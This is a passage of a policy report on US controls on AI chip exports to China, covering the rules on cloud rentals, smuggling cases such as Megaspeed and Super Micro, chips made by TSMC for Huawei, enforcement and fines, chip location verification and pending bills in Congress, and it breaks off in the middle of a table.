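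But a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators, which would give it 7,000 chips without any operator supplying enough to need a licence. Ordinary training would be much slower across ten sites, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model is easy to divide because each request is separate. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, falls in between, because the model's many attempts at a problem can happen anywhere but a central group of chips then updates the weights. Researchers have also developed training methods that need much less communication between sites. If a customer used its own software to join data centres that have no business connection, BIS would have to decide whether they were "linked".

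BIS's explanation of the rule is also unclear about whether the limit applies to each customer or to a data centre's total. In one place it refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, and in another to power supplied to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H200s from the same data centre. Each would be far below a per-customer limit, but together they would put the operator well over a limit on the total. Counting the total makes it harder to divide an order among several front companies, but it forces an operator to refuse small customers, or get a licence to serve them, because of what others have rented. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and this would be a sensible point to clarify.

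Nvidia may have more influence over operators than BIS does, since it decides who gets its newest chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners a week before the rule came out. If the quota is measured by capacity, it is much looser than the government's limit. A data centre with 5,000 H200s could then rent 2,450 of them to Chinese customers, more than three times what the rule allows without a licence.

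Some operators could avoid the rule by buying Huawei's chips. Few are likely to do so soon, because Huawei does not make enough even for Chinese customers. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, since their production probably relied on American technology. If Huawei's output grows, operators will be more likely to switch, because Chinese companies that have lost access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia would readily rent Huawei chips instead.

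Licensed H200s could also replace rented chips. If the 43,000 chips that BIS approved for Baidu are all H200s, they amount to about 57 times the limit for unlicensed rentals. If Beijing lets in more of the approved chips, Chinese companies will have less need to rent abroad, and the chips will be in China, where no American official can check how they are used.

### The two cloud bills

Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it isn't law. Lawler told Congress that the existing rules gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, ABC News reported. A second proposal on remote access, the Cloud Security Act, has support for similar reasons.

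Supporters want a statute partly because the November rule rests on an awkward legal argument. A court would have to accept that a chip has been "transferred" when its location and owner stay the same and only the customer changes. That fits BIS's definition, but BIS spent years telling companies that cloud computing fell outside its rules. ECRA protects BIS from most lawsuits over its regulations, so a court is most likely to consider the argument when BIS tries to penalise an operator. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

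If Congress gave BIS power over access to chips, BIS could also cover rentals from data centres inside the United States. The November rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that have never been exported, there is no export or foreign transfer for BIS to license. The rule therefore seems to restrict a rental in Malaysia but not the same rental in the United States.

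Many lawmakers also doubt that the administration will act. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Lawler's bill would only partly address this concern, because it would give BIS the power to control remote access without requiring it to do so. A later administration could still drop the controls.

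The main danger of such a bill is that, if Congress defined remote access broadly, BIS could require licences for ordinary online services that have nothing to do with training AI. BIS controls many kinds of software as well as chips, and foreign customers use some of that software on American servers every day. Limiting the new power to AI chips above a set amount of computing power would avoid most of this problem.

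## How do restricted chips reach China illegally?

Most smuggled AI chips reach China through intermediary companies that order servers from a supplier, lie about who will use them and ship them through a third country. Since January 2025, US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and published estimates range from about ten thousand to more than a million.

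### False buyers and third countries

A US exporter needs a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai. Until November 2026 it could send one to Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok without a licence, as long as neither the buyer nor its parent company was Chinese. Smugglers exploited this difference by having an intermediary place the order and name a company outside China as the user, so the first sale looked lawful on paper. The false declaration and the onward shipment to China were illegal. Some intermediaries were in the United States, where a company can buy chips without an export licence because the chips have not yet left the country.

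The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described several smuggling networks in a 2026 report. In one case, prosecutors allege that a Californian front company, ALX Solutions, sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Payment came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the customers named as the chips' users. Such payments are useful to investigators because someone in China still has to pay for the chips even when the smuggler invents a user.

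Other governments can prosecute buyers who lie about who will use the chips, even if they don't enforce US export rules. In February 2025, police in Singapore raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would use Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips.

Investigators can seldom follow chips to their final users in China. DeepSeek is the best-known company suspected of using smuggled chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which BIS doesn't allow into China. Nvidia called the kind of smuggling described "farfetched". In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek did have the chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but gave no public evidence.

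### The US prosecutions

The House committee lists five US cases from August 2025 to March 2026.

| Charges announced | Case | What prosecutors say was involved | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips | Two people charged with violating the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) |
| November 2025 | Janford Realtor, Florida | Nvidia chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand, with $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged with conspiracy to violate ECRA, smuggling and money laundering |
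| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | One guilty plea to smuggling and unlawful export activities; two others charged with conspiracy |
| March 2026 | Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips | Three people charged with conspiracy to violate ECRA, smuggling and conspiracy to defraud the United States |
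| March 2026 | Thai front companies | An attempt to order 750 servers worth $170 million | Three people charged with conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls |

The committee mentions only one guilty plea in these five cases, in Operation Gatekeeper, so most of this is still allegation. The cases also differ in size. Prosecutors said the Janford group got 400 A100s into China before agents stopped two further shipments. The Super Micro case involves more than 600 times as much money.

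The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025 and described the chips as vital to modern military applications. President Trump announced on the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Trump's announcement makes it harder for prosecutors to persuade a judge that the harm was grave, but it gives the defendants little legal defence, because exporting an H200 to China without a licence was a crime before the announcement and still is.

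The Super Micro case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on suppliers to check their customers. One of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company. According to the committee, the indictment accuses the three of using fabricated documents to deceive compliance auditors. Company checks meant to catch dishonest customers are much weaker if a senior insider helps those customers. The charges are against the individuals, not Super Micro.

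Prosecutors investigating the supply chain have sent Nvidia subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, Reuters reported in early December 2026. They regard the company as a witness, not the focus of the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). The requests concern Super Micro products and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

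### Megaspeed: the official record

BIS opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing activity it considered suspicious. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It published this chronology jointly with the Commerce Department in mid-November 2026 and announced no charges.

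According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026), the US government put Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on its trade blacklist on 23 November. The listing doesn't mean either company broke the law. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it is running its own inquiry (ABC News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe*, 2026).

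### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology. Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 agreements and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, totalling about $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it isn't the value of the chips Megaspeed bought.

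The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists five large orders for Nvidia systems, worth about $2.4 billion together. They cover 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips and 249 units of the newer GB300. The prices suggest that each server held the usual eight chips and each GB300 unit was a rack of 72, which would bring the total to about 70,000 chips.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded these orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Aivres can buy Nvidia hardware inside the United States without exporting anything, but it would still be responsible for what it then shipped abroad.

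Two of the orders seem to match agreements with Apex. One agreement covers 2,248 units, the same as the number of servers in the largest H200 order. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). Nvidia's specifications give a GB300 rack 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, so 249 racks provide exactly 44,820. On paper, Megaspeed bought much of this equipment to rent to Alibaba outside China. BIS didn't generally restrict such rentals until November 2026, so this part of the business may have been legal.

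Two entries from March 2025 are harder to explain. They record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 units and $1.52 billion for 440. That is about $3.45 million a unit, slightly more than Megaspeed agreed to pay for each GB300 rack. A customer that deposits the full price of the hardware looks more like a buyer than a renter, and Alibaba's subsidiary would have needed a licence to buy it.

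The GB300 order is also dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres delivered the racks, the "no sell" list failed to stop an indirect sale. But Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers fulfilled, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

The main allegation is that some of the hardware went to China, but the records Reuters reviewed don't show that. According to Stanciuc, the New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang. The Straits Times has also carried a report that Blackwell technology was in use at a site in China tied to her. If prosecutors can prove that Megaspeed's chips were in China without a licence, this is a smuggling case. Otherwise, it may mostly concern a rental business that the rules allowed.

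### Why Washington took so long to act

Megaspeed stayed off the blacklist for about 17 months after the site inspection. The delay mattered because Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, while blacklisting Megaspeed would have alerted every supplier that they needed a licence to supply it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to act. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A few days earlier, the department had said that it acted "strictly by the book". Trump thought Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a clash with China, and said he understood both sides.

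A less political explanation comes from the New York Times, which reported, citing unnamed sources, that Commerce paused its work in 2025 at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold off so that suspects don't destroy evidence or leave the country. That could justify a short delay, but it is less convincing for one of well over a year, since the suspects already knew about the inquiry from the site inspection.

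The newspaper also reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025. According to an unnamed Commerce official, the lawyer said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given permission. The newspaper said the investigators declined to meet and Kessler told them to handle the case according to the rules. House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on 19 November 2026 to ask what influence Nvidia had on the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

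Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, ABC News reported. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). US and Singaporean officers had inspected the company together three months before the request, so the two governments were cooperating at least some of the time.

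Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal relationship with Alice Huang raised national security concerns (Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026)). Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the day Megaspeed went on the blacklist. The board said it had taken advice from senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no security risk. It is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. It has also set up a committee of independent directors on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. None of this establishes that Nvidia or Jensen Huang broke export law.

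### How many chips have been smuggled?

Researchers and journalists have tried to measure smuggling in several ways. The simplest is to add up the US criminal cases. The two largest that involve actual shipments, Super Micro and Operation Gatekeeper, total about $2.66 billion. That is equivalent to nearly 90,000 chips at about $30,000 each, the per-chip price Megaspeed agreed to pay for its H100 and H200 servers.

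The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The think tank CNAS, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, cites unnamed analysts who estimate that more than a million "downgraded" Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

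| Source | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal cases | Adding up the two largest | Nearly 90,000 chips | Misses undetected smuggling; includes unproved claims and attempted exports |
| Financial Times | Contracts, filings and interviews | At least $1 billion in three months, or perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 chips | Covers a short period that may not be typical |
| CNAS | Reported cases, plus assumptions about unreported ones | 10,000 to several hundred thousand in 2024 | The result depends heavily on the assumptions |
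| CSIS | Not explained | More than 1 million since October 2022 | May include chips that were legal to sell |

The CSIS figure is the least useful. Nvidia designed its downgraded chips, such as the H20, to be legal to sell in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that Nvidia would openly sell more than a million H20s there that year. A total for downgraded chips could therefore consist mostly of legal sales, and it would exclude the full-strength H100s and Blackwells that smugglers most want.

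The other estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, but the bigger problem is estimating the total from known cases. Finding 30,000 chips would imply a total of 60,000 if investigators catch half of all smuggled chips, but 300,000 if they catch a tenth. There is no good way to measure the detection rate, because successful smugglers leave few records and their customers have reason to stay quiet. Chips that dealers resell inside China can also appear in more than one report.

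Researchers must also decide whether to count chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Megaspeed's 70,000 chips would be half of CNAS's middle figure for 2024, although the orders run into 2025. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely, they should be left out of a count of smuggled hardware but included in an estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

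CNAS's range seems the most credible because it reflects how little anyone knows. Even its middle figure is substantial, given that US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Most of the smuggled Nvidia chips were also probably better than Huawei's.

### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei obtained an even larger supply by having parts for its own AI chips made in Taiwan under another company's name. Since 2020, TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. In October 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of the company's main AI processors, and found that TSMC had made its central piece of silicon.

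According to the House committee, TSMC had produced nearly three million of these pieces, known as chiplets, for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo ordered them as its own products and then passed them to Huawei. CSIS's figure of more than two million is compatible with the committee's. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

This deception concealed whose design the chiplets were. Unlike server smuggling, it didn't require anyone to get a finished product past customs under a false name, because TSMC made the chiplets to order and shipped them to the customer it had on file. TSMC could have discovered the lie by comparing the design with Huawei's existing products or asking harder questions about why a small company needed so many large chips. It has faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. BIS can impose civil fines for unintentional violations, so it wouldn't have to prove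 that TSMC knew about Huawei. BIS introduced the foundry rule in January 2025 to make such orders harder to place.

Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two chiplets, so three million chiplets could make up to 1.5 million processors. That is more than ten times CNAS's middle estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled in 2024, and more than seven years of Huawei's production at the rate US officials estimated for 2025. The committee considers the 910C roughly comparable to an H100, though other assessments put it somewhat behind. Some chiplets will have been faulty or damaged during packaging, but this one deception probably gave China more computing power than several years of server smuggling.

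The stockpile also makes Huawei's manufacturing look stronger than it is. According to an Institute for Progress analysis cited by the committee, every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart by researchers by October 2025 contained stockpiled foreign components. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory to turn the chiplets into working processors. The institute estimated that China would make enough of it in 2026 for only about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. This shortage gives smugglers a reason to bring in memory as well as finished AI chips.

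## What limits enforcement, and what would strengthen it?

BIS polices a worldwide trade in AI chips with about a dozen officers abroad and an annual budget smaller than some individual server orders. It depends on exporters to check their customers and on foreign governments to let its officers in. By 9 December 2026, Congress was close to passing a defence bill that would require companies to track exported chips and would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

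### How BIS finds and punishes violations

BIS does part of its enforcement before anything ships. A licence can limit who may use the chips and where, and can require the exporter to report deliveries. BIS can also visit a foreign buyer before granting the licence or after the chips arrive. At a data centre, an officer can compare the serial numbers on the servers with the export records and ask who is using the servers.

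If a host government prevents a visit, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can add a buyer to this list after 60 days without a visit and move it to the much stricter Entity List after another 60 days.

Other leads come from customs filings, banks' reports of suspicious payments, tips from competitors, and companies' reports of their own violations. Self-reporting usually lowers the fine, and BIS treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as a reason to raise it.

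BIS can itself punish a company through an administrative case, which may end in a fine, a ban on receiving US exports, or both. It generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to break the rules. If a violation looks wilful, BIS refers it to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors can seek prison sentences but must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

Criminal and civil cases often end together. Cadence, the chip-design software company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million to settle criminal and civil charges, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Cadence had supplied design tools through front organisations to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List.

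### A small agency

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. That money pays for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The servers in the Super Micro smuggling case alone were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget.

In public counts from 2024 and 2025, BIS had roughly 150 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the CNAS study of chip smuggling. BIS carried out about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2023, some by teams sent from the United States. Those checks covered all controlled goods, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

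American companies export more than $2 trillion of goods a year, and BIS also has jurisdiction over many later sales between foreign countries. It processes nearly 40,000 licence applications a year.

The comparison makes enforcement look somewhat harder than it is, because most of that trade needs no licence. Few companies design AI chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. The 249 racks listed in Megaspeed's records would draw around 30 megawatts, so an inspector who finds a half-empty building with a small power connection has good reason to suspect that the racks are elsewhere. A few dozen more officers, concentrated in the countries where smugglers operate, could probably check most of the large sites.

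### Why violations are hard to prove

Because the Entity List identifies buyers by name, the owners of a listed buyer can register another company. BIS then has to discover the new company, gather evidence and get agreement from other departments before it can list it.

US inspectors have trouble checking exported chips in person. In China they need the government's permission in advance, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them, according to a bipartisan letter from House members quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. A buyer with a month's notice can move servers in or out before the inspectors arrive. Outside China the host government must still agree to the visit, though some are willing, as Singapore was with Megaspeed.

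Even a successful visit may not lead to quick action, as the 17-month delay in blacklisting Megaspeed showed. A federal indictment has since alleged that the company helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

It is also hard to prove what a dealer knew. When sales to Malaysia generally needed no licence, a dealer with a plausible purchase order could say that the customer had lied, and investigators had to find emails or payments suggesting that the dealer knew the truth. The November 2026 licence requirement should help, because BIS can now fine a dealer who sends a covered server to a Malaysian-owned company without a licence, whatever the dealer believed about the server's final destination.

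The House Select Committee on the CCP also wants chief executives to certify personally that applications for high-risk licences are accurate and that the company has investigated its customer. Executives would be liable for false statements they made knowingly or recklessly. The recklessness standard would let prosecutors charge an executive who ignored obvious warnings, without proving that the executive knew the statement was false. It might also make honest executives refuse difficult but lawful sales.

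### Are the fines large enough?

The maximum administrative fine per violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so for large chip sales the maximum is twice the transaction value.

Suppose a dealer diverts $100 million worth of servers at a profit of $30 million. BIS can fine the dealer up to $200 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the expected fine is at most $20 million, which is less than the profit. Even with the maximum fine, the chance has to exceed 15 per cent before the expected fine is more than the profit, and nobody knows how likely chip smugglers are to be caught.

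BIS doesn't always seek the maximum fine. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales of about $1.1 billion to Huawei, when the maximum was more than $2 billion. BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of twice the profit removes the financial incentive only if a company expects at least a 50% chance of being caught.

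In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That was twice the value of the shipments, the most BIS could impose. Cadence paid roughly three times the value of its illegal sales, but only because the total included criminal penalties.

The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that the caps on fines are so low that exporters skimp on checking their customers. That seems right for large, solvent companies, although Seagate's case suggests that BIS could also use more of its existing power. Higher fines would do little about front companies, which can close before BIS collects anything. The people who run them have more to fear from arrest, and their suppliers have more to fear from losing access to Nvidia's chips.

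### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to deal with renamed companies by extending the Entity List to businesses at least half owned by listed parties. Exporters had to add together all the listed parties' stakes, including indirect ones. If one listed company held 30 per cent of a chip distributor and another held 25 per cent, exporters needed the same licences to supply the distributor as to supply a listed company.

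The rule also shifted the job of researching a buyer's ownership to the exporter, which could previously just search for the buyer's name. An exporter that couldn't work out the ownership percentages had to resolve the question or apply for a licence.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. At the end of October 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce under which China suspended new restrictions on rare-earth exports and the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. The administration suspended it because American manufacturers needed the minerals, not because BIS had found fault with it.

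The one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the truce, which runs to the same date. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will then return automatically. Exporters therefore have to either keep their ownership records up to date for a rule that may never return or risk being unprepared if it does.

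The trade may have been worthwhile, since a shortage of rare earths would have hurt American factories, including some that supply the armed forces. But it gave listed companies more than a year to reorganise. A bill called the STOP Shells Act would put the ownership test into statute, so an administration could suspend it in a negotiation only if Congress had included a waiver allowing that.

Even when the rule is in force, a listed company can avoid it by keeping 49 per cent of a subsidiary and selling the rest to a friendly investor. The rule would not have covered Honor either, because Huawei sold the whole business.

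### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would give BIS evidence that doesn't depend on ownership records or on a visit. It measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and keeps the matching public key.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
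4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to go both ways. This gives an upper limit on the chip's distance:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

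Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so the real distance is normally shorter than the distance calculated using the speed of light. A cautious inspector uses the speed of light anyway, because a smuggler might use a radio link for part of the route.

Suppose an exporter has sold servers to a data centre in Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of their chips after 5 milliseconds, that chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The table shows the minimum reply times from Johor Bahru and from three places in China, assuming no delay in the equipment.

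| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Shortest delay at the speed of light | Shortest delay through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | about 25 km | 0.2 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Southern Hainan | about 1,970 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Shanghai | about 3,800 km | 25 ms | 38 ms |

A reply in 5 milliseconds rules out all three Chinese locations. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor Bahru, since it could be elsewhere in Malaysia or in Sumatra. Servers in other cities can narrow the area, because each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server.

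The method can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer, because a smuggler can only slow a reply down. If the network is busy and the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,500 kilometres, which includes both Johor Bahru and Shanghai. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

This works well in Malaysia, which is far from China, but poorly in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China, and the chip may take longer than that to produce the signature.

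A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Johor Bahru, which would answer the exporter while the chip worked in Shanghai. Good hardware makes extracting the key difficult and expensive, and the smuggler would have to do it for every chip. Disconnecting the chips is much easier, but then the exporter gets no answer. If one server stops responding, the cause might be a broken network, but it looks very suspicious if 500 stop together.

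The test also does not identify the user. A chip that a Shanghai company rents in Johor Bahru passes every time, so BIS would still need its separate rules on remote access.

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already contain the kind of key this requires, so the company could add the test to many of them through software. But smugglers have no reason to install that software on chips they already hold.

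### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants to make chip tracking compulsory. His bill, as introduced in 2025, gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips, according to the text published by the US Congress. Exporters would also have to notify the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

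Later drafts left more room for other methods. An amendment submitted to the US House of Representatives (2026) in June gave the secretary a year and called for a mechanism that could reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. By early December, according to Faisal, the bill called for "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

The second option could be much weaker, depending on how BIS writes the regulation. If inventory monitoring means that a customer counts its own servers and sends in a list, it would add little protection, because smugglers already forge paperwork. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case used dummy servers to deceive auditors. Dummy servers would pass a visual count but fail a test that required a signed reply, because they have no key to sign it with.

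Industry groups oppose the idea altogether. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to congressional leaders arguing that even the impression of tighter US government control over American technology does harm, and that the bill would reinforce the perception that US products "cannot be trusted". A foreign government buying chips for its tax office, for example, may well prefer a supplier that doesn't report to the US government.

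There is evidence for this worry. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, though no law required such features at the time. But China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so it might have found another reason to summon Nvidia.

Supporters can reply that a location test reveals very little. The chip signs a random number, and the server estimates its distance from the chip. The test doesn't need access to the customer's data or the ability to switch the chip off. Smuggling also damages trust, and has already led to licence requirements for every covered shipment to most buyers in Malaysia. A buyer there might prefer a chip that can prove its location to a long wait for a licence, though BIS is not obliged to offer that trade.

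Nvidia has weakened the industry's case by adopting a form of tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. Three days later Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

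A company's own condition of sale is still different from a legal mandate, because Nvidia can change its software without asking Congress. That lets it fix flaws quickly, but it could also weaken the tracking if it starts to reduce sales. The law should probably specify what a mechanism must verify and let engineers choose the method. It should also forbid remote shutdown and limit what data the mechanism collects, which would address much of the objection about trust.

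### Bringing allied equipment makers into line

Tracking finished chips does not stop China from making its own, but China still needs foreign machines to make them. The United States can restrict Applied Materials directly, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. If only the American company stops selling, Chinese factories can buy some of the same kinds of machine from its competitors.

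Cooperation with allies has worked before. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and the House Select Committee on the CCP credits this with preventing China from making 5-nanometre chips at scale. Governments did not impose a countrywide ban on ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, and China's share of ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

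The MATCH Act would apply controls on the most important chipmaking tools to all of China. It would direct the State and Commerce departments to seek matching restrictions from allies first. If the allies haven't acted within 150 days, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. It can do this because their machines contain American technology, such as the light sources ASML makes in San Diego.

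A countrywide ban means BIS doesn't have to decide which Chinese factory a machine is really for. The committee cites a Shanghai plant belonging to Huali Microelectronics, which Reuters reported was preparing a 7-nanometre production line. The plant wasn't on the Entity List, so it could have bought most of its equipment before officials agreed that the plant was advanced enough to restrict.

The Dutch government has objected to the bill on ASML's behalf, according to Roll Call. It has a commercial interest, as ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The Netherlands also already licenses exports of ASML's more advanced machines, and the bill would let Washington overrule its decisions. US industry groups said the measure would undermine American diplomacy.

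Congress has softened the bill in response to some of this pressure. The original would have banned companies from servicing restricted tools in China, where machines need constant repairs and spare parts. Faisal reports that the December version would let ASML and others apply for US permission to do so. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, said the revised bill would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies can now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

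The threat is probably useful as long as Washington seldom has to carry it out. ASML can't replace its American components quickly, so it would have to comply in the short term. Over ten years, repeated use of this power would give European and Japanese companies a good reason to design American parts out of their machines, and the United States would lose its leverage.

### Paying informers

Insiders often know about a diversion long before BIS does. In one Texas case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name. Any of them could have given investigators information that an inspector in Malaysia might have spent months trying to find.

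The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025 by the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would pay people whose information leads to large export-control fines. They would get 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. For a fine as large as the one Applied Materials paid, that would be about $25 million to $76 million, enough to persuade a well-paid executive to risk a career. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, already runs a similar scheme for securities fraud.

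Rewards would also bring in many weak tips, and BIS would need staff to sort through them. Because rewards depend on someone paying a fine, an employee who exposes a front company with no assets might get nothing, so the scheme would work best against established companies. A fixed minimum reward for tips that stop a shipment would cover more of the important cases.

### What survived in the defence bill

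Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which makes it a convenient place to attach unrelated measures. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains sections on forests and water projects. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the previous year's version. This time, according to The Business Times, Huang's testimony and the Megaspeed affair increased support for restrictions in both parties.

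The table shows which measures were in the text released on 8 December 2026, as press reports describe it.

| Measure | Position in the December text | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
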